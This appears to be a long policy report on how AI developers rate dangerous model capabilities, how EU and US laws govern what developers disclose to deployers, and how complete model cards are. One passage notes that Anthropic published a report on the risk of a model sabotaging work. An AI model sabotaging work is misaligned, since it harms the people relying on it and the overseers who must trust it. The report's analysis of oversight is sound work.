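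In its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, Anthropic commits to analysing the risk that remains after mitigations and to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. A deployer looking for a developer's view of residual risk would do better to start with these reports than with a capability threshold. The reports do not come out with each new model, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

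### GPT-5 and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

In August 2025 OpenAI treated a model as High in biology and chemistry without having shown that it met that threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but as a precaution it switched on the safeguards that a High rating requires. It had already done the same for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users.

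The decision applied only to gpt-5-thinking, the part of GPT-5 that works through harder problems. GPT-5 also included a faster model, gpt-5-main, and software that chose between the two for each question. The summary "GPT-5 is High in biology" is both firmer and broader than OpenAI's finding.

From the developer's side, it is reasonable to use one label whether or not the evidence of a dangerous ability is firm, because the safeguards are the same in both cases. If OpenAI can't tell whether a model has the ability, waiting for proof could mean releasing it without protection. The biotechnology firm would have the same requests blocked either way, so it could ignore the difference when choosing a model that suits its scientists.

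The difference matters when a deployer uses the label as evidence about the model. In August 2025, OpenAI said it didn't know whether someone like the biotechnology firm's junior technician could do something new and dangerous with gpt-5-thinking. The firm's security team would therefore be wrong to write "confirmed" in its risk register, but also wrong to dismiss the label as a formality, because OpenAI was concerned enough to add extra safeguards.

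A label can also stay the same when the evidence changes. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and later concluded that it was. A deployer who noticed only the word "Critical" would have missed the change. A short explanation with the label, such as "Treated as High because we could not rule it out", would prevent this mistake.

### What a lower rating leaves out

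Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its capability levels, because the model should not have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the scenarios the company tracks. That reasoning holds for those scenarios, but a model that seems safe because it has no alarming label could still leak account details or believe a customer's invented story.

Some serious abilities are also missing from a company's list of thresholds. In its 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. A future OpenAI model could therefore be extraordinarily persuasive without getting a High rating for it. Google DeepMind has a Critical level for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. A bank worried about scams could conclude little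 from the absence of a rating for these abilities at either company.

Developers can also be unsure that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a further precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging work. A deployer who saw only "threshold not crossed" would not know how close or how disputed the decision was.

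A rating may also be older than the model version in use. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether abilities have increased enough to undermine its earlier reasoning, and repeats the full assessment only if they have. This saves a lot of testing on minor updates, but a deployer who upgrades may be relying on a judgement about an earlier version.

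Google DeepMind's new Tracked levels fill a gap in its framework, which before April 2026 had no formal level for a model that could contribute to a significant biological attack but not a severe one. The company now applies a proportionate assessment and mitigation process at that lower level, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A deployer comparing an older Google model with a newer one should therefore check which levels existed when the company assessed each.

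### Comparing levels between companies

Google DeepMind and OpenAI define "Critical" differently for biology. Google DeepMind's Critical level concerns attackers with low to medium resources. OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts making new threats, or a model that completes production by itself. Google DeepMind's Critical is much closer to OpenAI's High, which concerns people with basic training. A deployer who compared the two companies' models by label would rank a Google model too high or an OpenAI model too low.

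The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. GPT-4 came out that year, so Anthropic's baseline might already include some help that OpenAI would count as new.

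Each company defines its threshold for AI research partly by comparison with its own staff. OpenAI asks whether a model helps as much as giving each of its researchers an assistant would, compared with their output in 2024. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agreed about what it can do.

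*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of the policies describe levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require strong new mitigations. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and eight include conditions for halting development. The policies therefore have a common purpose and a similar structure, but they don't have a common scale. A deployer comparing suppliers would have to compare the underlying abilities: who the attacker is, what they are doing, which tools they start with, and which safeguards are switched on.

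### Anthropic's difficulties with its own thresholds

Developers can also find the definitions hard to apply. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was built on "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not determine whether they had passed it.

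Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer can therefore study the question for a year and still have no clear answer for deployers about the model currently on sale.

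The wording of a threshold can be as troublesome as the testing, as it was with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, which are different because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of improvement.

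Anthropic now uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not the 18-fold gain many readers would have guessed.

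In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. People had asked whether it would be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, because there would be a strong argument that the steady trend would continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something it can check. Anthropic's own specialists needed three versions in less than five months, so a bank's risk manager is unlikely to understand the threshold correctly from a summary.

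The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow on its own. Its reasons included the ambiguity, slow government action and the danger that a careful company would pause while less careful ones continued. The ambiguity by itself doesn't explain the weaker promise, since Anthropic had been able to apply safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. The danger of pausing alone seems to have mattered more. A deployer who assumes from the 2023 policy that Anthropic would stop at the next threshold is relying on a commitment that has changed.

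### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an independent review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included failing to put a number on the risk a company would tolerate and failing to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development.

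These scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. They measure how well a company plans to manage risk, so a framework could score well and still confuse a bank that deploys the model. But the missing numbers matter to deployers too, because if a company hasn't decided how much risk it will accept, nobody can explain to a deployer what "acceptable" means.

Specialists also disagree with particular thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI had set them, especially in cybersecurity, and notes that the framework contains very little about the tests themselves. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A deployer therefore can't fully understand a label from its definition, because its meaning also depends on how the company's staff apply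 it.

### The case for expert language

Developers have a good reason not to write thresholds for customers. Their own staff use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, tighten security or stop, so they need wording that covers only the cases they are worried about. Governments and researchers also need this wording to check whether a company has kept its promises.

A plain-language version of a capability threshold can leave out parts of the definition, as OpenAI's description of its Critical cybersecurity threshold shows. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and turn them into working attacks, with no human help, across many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. The other is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. When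 OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it referred to unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems". This wording is much easier to read, but it omits the severity levels and the second way to qualify, and it describes the systems as well-protected rather than "critical".

The software company probably doesn't need those details to decide whether to limit its agent's network access, but an outside expert would need all of them to check whether OpenAI had applied its own rule. If OpenAI replaced the definition with the plain version, it could also more easily claim later that a model had or hadn't met it. A plain explanation beside the technical definition would serve both readers.

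This defence of technical language applies only to terms that experts use precisely. "Zero-day" has an agreed meaning, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and saves specialists from spelling it out. "Meaningful", "significantly" and Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift" are ordinary words, and a virologist is no better placed than a banker to know how much help is "meaningful". Such words leave the developer room for judgement, which may be unavoidable while the science is immature.

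### What readers do with words for uncertainty

Research on climate reports gives some idea of how people interpret such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. The panel publishes the definitions, much as AI developers publish their frameworks.

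*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood the panel's words for probability. In the study, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities that the words conveyed. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's list of meanings, and others read versions with the numerical range printed next to the words. Their estimates differed substantially from the official meanings, even when they had the list. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought the estimates closer to those meanings.

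Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. Readers generally took the panel's terms, such as "very likely" and "very unlikely", to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Adding numerical ranges to the sentences again helped readers tell the terms apart.

The experiments concerned probabilities, whereas a capability level describes what a model can do, so the effect may differ in size. The finding about the list is still discouraging for developers who define their terms in a separate framework, because the volunteers misjudged the words even with a single short list in front of them. A deployer who reads "High" in a launch announcement would have to find a long document to learn what it means.

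Developers could immediately start explaining some of their terms where they use them. OpenAI could write "severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage)" wherever the phrase appears in a summary, so that a bank's risk manager would see that it doesn't refer to card fraud. It could also add "compared with tools available in 2021" next to the word "help". Next to "cannot rule out", developers could give their estimate of how likely the model is to have the ability. OpenAI gave no such estimate when it classified GPT-5. Even a rough range would help a deployer distinguish a remote possibility from a probable one, though developers might reasonably worry that readers would trust the figure too much.

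## What the law makes developers tell deployers

Developers began publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but the law now requires some disclosure. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. Under the EU rules, regulators can see detailed test results, while businesses that build on a model get a shorter set of documents that omits those results. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their results, but not to explain what the results mean for a deployer's product.

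### Article 53 and its two annexes

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documents (European Commission, *Article 53*). One covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and the developer hands it over only on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The other is for downstream providers, businesses that plan to build the model into an AI system. *Annex XI* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) and *Annex XII* (reproduced by the European Commission) list the minimum contents.

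| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable systems, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Release date, distribution methods, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output formats | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Instructions and tools for integration | Yes | Yes |
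| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Not listed | Yes |
| Training data | In detail | Type, origin and preparation |
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No |
| Detailed evaluation methods and results | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |
| Adversarial testing and alignment training | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |

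"Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable models. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a model is included automatically if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the AI Office can add others. The category is separate from "high-risk", the Act's term for uses such as hiring or credit assessment, and from OpenAI's "High" rating. The software company's coding agent could run on a model with systemic risk and a Critical rating, yet not be a high-risk system itself.

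Annex XII doesn't require developers to give downstream providers evaluation results, but it sets only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documents to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this purpose. The software company could argue that it can't understand a coding model's capabilities without knowing that the model can break into well-protected systems. The bank would find it harder to argue that it needs a virology score, because it uses the model to answer questions about card fees. Article 53 doesn't specify how much testing detail a good understanding requires.

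Many deployers fall outside the rule. The bank gets the documents if it builds its own assistant, because it is then a downstream provider, but if it buys a finished assistant, the documents go to the seller, and Article 53 doesn't require the seller to pass them on. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters don't have to produce either set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk.

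### What the Code of Practice adds

A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the part on documentation, in which signatories agree to give downstream providers the relevant entries from a standard form and to keep those entries up to date.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes beside each entry to show who should receive it. The form has no entry for evaluation results. Downstream providers get less precise information than the AI Office on some points, such as a range for the number of parameters instead of a figure.

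The form's closest equivalent to a safety warning is an entry of up to 300 words listing either the kinds of AI system the model suits or the kinds it should not go into. The form's examples include autonomous systems and cybersecurity. Because either list is enough, a developer can complete the entry without naming any unsuitable systems, although it must also link to any acceptable use policy it has.

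Deployers may learn more by asking the developer questions, which the code allows. Signatories must publish contact details and supply, normally within 14 days, any additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The software company could ask which tools a model had during its hacking tests, and the biotechnology firm could ask how often the biology filters block requests about routine experiments. But each would have to know what to ask, and the developer could still withhold trade secrets.

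The code covers test results in a separate safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces. Developers of models with systemic risk agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They also agree to publish a high-level summary of the results and safeguards, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details for security or commercial reasons, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. Deployers might therefore find no published summary for some models.

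The same chapter sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. These deadlines do not apply to warning other businesses that use the same model. Signatories must tell downstream providers where to report incidents.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every developer it covers must state the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use.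 That phrase may not cover terms that apply only to some customers, such as members of a programme for vetted security professionals.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller company could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any test results.

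California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore covers some disasters too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's thresholds, but not the bank's $50 million fraud.

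A developer can satisfy SB 53 by including the required information in a system card. The law sets no minimum length or format for the summaries and only encourages developers to follow industry best practice, so a card much less detailed than the one for GPT-6 Astra could still comply. Another provision gives deployers some protection by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

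Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks, including how they define and assess capability thresholds. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These updates would help a deployer follow a document that changes as often as Anthropic's policy.

Deployers will learn less from California's incident reports. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. If another company's coding agent caused such an incident, the software company could not rely on the summary to identify the model.

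New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish their models' intended uses and general conditions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports as identical to California's. Developers can therefore write one report for both states, but deployers will gain little new information from New York's law.

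Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in a US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might help a deployer decide how much to trust a developer's claims, but it would not assess the deployer's own product.

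| Law or code | Recipient | Required content | Gap for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Authorities, on request | Detailed evaluation methods and results for models with systemic risk | The deployer does not receive them |
| EU AI Act, Annex XII | Downstream providers | Intended uses, acceptable use policy, integration details, training data | No evaluation results, and nothing for a business that buys a finished product |
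| EU code, transparency chapter (voluntary) | Downstream providers | The standard form, and necessary further information on request | No entry for evaluation results; the business must know what to ask |
| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | The public | A high-level summary of risk results and safeguards, where necessary | No summary for some models |
| California SB 53 | The public | Intended uses and general conditions on use; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and results | No set level of detail and no advice for particular products |
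| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public | The same report as in California | The same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Auditors, from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers | The audits do not assess the deployer's product |

### A recruitment system built on someone else's model

A business may have to prove things about its product that only the model's developer knows. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They considered a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to help read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, while a human recruiter makes the final decision. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the business that builds the system must show that it meets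 requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

Punzi and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. One question is whether the builder can see the whole computation behind an applicant's score, including the part performed by another company's model. Another is what faults in an outside system could cause errors. The builder can answer some questions by testing, for example by submitting invented CVs to look for bias. If the model is open, the builder can also analyse which features of a CV affected the score. If it is closed, the builder has to rely more on the developer's documents.

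The builder is legally responsible for the finished system, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that the law does not guarantee the builder the information it needs. They describe Annex XII as a "strict subset" of Annex XI and find that the Code of Practice largely fails to fill the gap. "Strict subset" is slightly too strong, because Annex XII includes a few practical details that Annex XI does not, such as maximum input sizes. These details would not help the builder explain a score or assess a danger, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

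The study analyses what the law guarantees. It does not record a bank asking a developer for information and being refused, and some developers may supply more than the law requires. The missing information concerns fairness and design more than weapons or hacking. But a business that wanted dangerous capability results would depend on the same documents and requests, and would have the same difficulty if the developer provided only the legal minimum.

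The AI Act offers a partial remedy in Article 25(4), which requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. Until it does, a large bank may be able to negotiate for test details that a small recruitment agency could not get.

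A 2026 amendment to the Act gives the builder more time to obtain the information by postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses affected. The amendment did not stop the AI Office from gaining the power, in August 2026, to fine developers of general-purpose models who fail to supply their documents.

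A deployer who picks a model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, is unlikely to find an explanation of how its developer complies with the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, and found about 1,500 entries that mentioned the Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible, and some assigned responsibility to downstream users. The small number of mentions isn't evidence of widespread violations, because most models on the site are far from the frontier and a developer can document a model without naming the Act.

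### Arguments against requiring more disclosure

The security argument against disclosure to deployers is strongest for the full file that regulators can request, because some test details could help an attacker and anything a developer sent to thousands of client organisations would be nearly public.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect, sometimes from their own customers. OpenAI sells a coding agent, so explaining particular design choices to the software company could help a competitor. Punzi and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure can be proportionate, although the limits leave the builder with less evidence of compliance.

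Neither argument is a good reason to withhold the facts a deployer most needs, such as which tools a model had in a test and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI published much of this for Astra. SB 53 lets a developer remove sensitive details from its published documents, but the developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. A similar rule for the EU's downstream documents would at least let the software company know that something was missing.

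Another fair objection is that more paperwork would be costly. A small business would struggle with 488 questions about one system, and Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately. EU legislators have recently been trying to reduce such burdens. The European Parliament approved the 2026 amendment, which it presented as a simplification, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. A developer could write a short list of required facts once for all its customers, which would take much less work than answering each customer separately. The list would also be easier to use than a longer system card.

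### Proposals for sharing duties

Only the deployer knows what happens to a model after the developer has tested and released it. Williams and colleagues consider how regulators could divide responsibility between developers and businesses that modify their models. They count both further training and "scaffolding", the supporting software that lets a model work as an agent, as modification. Their proposals therefore cover the software company, but probably not the bank if it uses the model unchanged.

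Regulators could impose duties directly on businesses that modify models, such as testing the modified models for new dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. This would reach the companies whose changes create the risk, but there are many of them, in many countries and of very different sizes. And a company that adds tools to a model could hardly check whether they had made it more dangerous without knowing which tools the developer had already tested.

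Regulators could instead make the original developer guard against dangerous modifications, for example by limiting what customers may change. Far fewer companies would have to comply, and they generally have more money and expertise. However, a developer might block harmless modifications too. If its precautions failed, the regulator might have no power to act against the business that modified the model.

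A lighter approach would be for governments to clarify how existing liability law applies to deployers, or to issue voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This would cost little but might not prevent the most serious harms.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for developers and deployers, and including modification risks in any rules for developers. They would keep direct duties in reserve for deployers that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense because guidance and better information from developers would make any later duties on deployers more realistic.

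The EU already imposes limited direct duties. The code's transparency chapter recognises that a business can become the provider of a model it modifies, in which case its documentation duties cover only the modification. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI Office expected very few businesses to become providers this way. A company that only adds tools around a model may not count as having modified it, even if the tools make the product considerably more capable.

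### Warnings and liability

A published warning can also affect who pays for harm. In US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. The injured person generally has to show that the manufacturer should have given a better warning and that this warning would have prevented the harm. That could be difficult after an AI-assisted attack, because the attacker's decision comes between the missing warning and the injury.

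Under the "learned intermediary" rule, which most US states follow, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing physician does not normally have to warn the patient as well, because the physician understands the warning, knows the patient and controls access to the drug. Some courts have made exceptions where no physician makes a decision about each patient, as in certain mass vaccination programmes.

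A related rule for industrial materials may be a closer match for AI models. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can rely on its buyer to warn others if that reliance is reasonable and the supplier either warned the buyer adequately or sold to a buyer that was already knowledgeable enough. By that reasoning, a developer could not escape responsibility just by sending a bank a system card if it had no reason to think the bank would understand it.

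Courts have begun to consider failure-to-warn claims about AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. A mother had sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used a chatbot app heavily. Her claims included failure to warn, and one of them treated Google as the supplier of a component of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case concerned warnings to users and their families, so it did not decide what a developer must tell a deployer. Legal scholars have discussed the learned intermediary rule for medical AI, where a physician may still check the software's advice.

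Warnings about dangerous capabilities are least like drug warnings when the end user is the threat. A side-effect warning lets patients take precautions, but telling criminals that a coding agent is good at hacking gives them a reason to sign up. The software company would have to act on the warning itself, by restricting the agent's tools or checking who its users are, because passing the warning on to its 100,000 users would protect nobody.

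A deployer could fairly take on responsibility only if it understood what the model might do in its product, which precautions the developer had left to it, and how to carry them out. The software company can act on OpenAI's advice to hold an agent's risky changes for human approval, but not on the statement alone that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. Of the three businesses, the biotechnology firm is the closest to a physician, because its scientists can understand a warning about biology and it controls who enters the laboratory. The bank lacks the expertise to interpret a virology result and has no control over what the model learned in training.

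Liability could also encourage developers to write worse warnings. A developer worried about lawsuits might list every conceivable danger, making it harder for the software company to notice the one that applies to its agent. A deployer that ignored a clear warning could fare worse in court than one that never received a warning, because the injured person could prove that the deployer knew of the danger. SB 53 requires only a summary on the developer's website, which might not count as a warning to a business that never saw it but could still be evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

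## Whether deployers read and use model documentation

A developer can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a summary, even if no deployer opens it. Researchers know much more about what such documents contain than about whether deployers open them, understand them or make different decisions because of them. One team scanned 450,000 model cards for missing content, but a study of whether people understood a card involved 30 people, and the closest test of whether documentation affects decisions involved 115. Most of this research covers the short model cards on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, rather than the long system cards that developers publish with frontier models.

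### What model cards leave out

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, about 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

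Only 8.1% of model cards with a section on uses described improper or unsuitable uses, so even a card with the right headings could lack a useful warning.

Two years later, much of the risk information was copied. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that 14% discussed risks. Of those, 96% had the same wording as another card in a set of 2,672. Copying can be reasonable, because a modified model often shares the biases of the original. But a deployer can't learn from the copied text what the modification changed, such as whether it weakened the safety training. Staff short of time also sometimes reuse text that describes a different system, according to *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), which reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies.

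More recent samples contain more about safety, though often not in a form a deployer could use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned safety evaluation, often only superficially. Across those cards and the documents for five frontier models, it counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A deployer comparing several models therefore can't look under the same heading in each card.

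Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, 376 had fields specifically about safety, and 256 had documentation with at least one keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But a keyword count can't distinguish a test result from a one-line disclaimer, and Chae and colleagues found many disclaimers. Safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

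| Study | Sample | Cards with safety or risk content |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards, July 2024 | 14% discussed risks |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | About 65% mentioned safety evaluation |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | 75.2% had safety fields |

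The higher figures in the lower rows don't show that documentation improved, because the two older samples include many obscure models, the newest includes only the most popular ones, and each team measured something different.

A deployer can also read a card carefully and miss a rule that applies to the model. Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up nearly a fifth of the sample, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the cards or licences. Most Qwen models have an open-source licence that grants broad rights to use them, so the biotechnology firm could find the policy and still not know whether it was binding. Cards also usually do not disclose whether a developer trained the model on another model's outputs, though such training could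 explain why the model refuses some requests and not others.

A model card also describes only one part of a deployer's product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine that needs a whole car around it. The paper proposes documents that cover the entire system and include a running record of fixed safety flaws, each with its own identifying number. A company that deploys a coding agent could use such a record to check whether an update had repaired a known problem. The proposal draws on the team's experience with software security, and they did not test it on users.

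Missing content is a smaller problem for hosted frontier models. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 describe extensive safety testing and that Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 report it in even more detail. They also had three language models grade how complete the public documentation of 50 models was. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. These grades reflect how much detail the documents give on each topic, so a developer could get the top score even if the results it described in detail were alarming.

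### Why downloads are a poor measure of readers

Researchers have rarely measured directly how many people read model cards, but they have studied download counts, which Hugging Face records for every model.

Liang and colleagues ran a trial in November 2022. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control for general shifts in traffic.

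Liang and colleagues uploaded the model cards in two batches. In the batch of 16 models, average downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak, because they uploaded the smaller batch only a week later and the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads.

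A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that popular models have longer cards. It used data from February 2026 to compare the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least-downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. Of the 31 features studied, the length of the card's main text contributed most to predicting popularity. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software.

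Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the extra words concerned risk. Of the 18 popular cards they read, 17 had a block of code and 12 had some material on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse. Chae and colleagues counted governance-related keywords in the documentation of their 500 popular models and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. A popular model's card may be long mainly because it explains how to install and run the model.

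Even a clear rise in downloads after a developer improved a card wouldn't show that deployers were making better decisions about risk. Automated scripts also download models, so one company's software can raise the count repeatedly without anyone reading the card. The link between card length and popularity may also have little to do with people reading the cards, since a well-known developer with a large staff can both attract users and write long documents. Wu and colleagues do not claim that longer cards make models popular.

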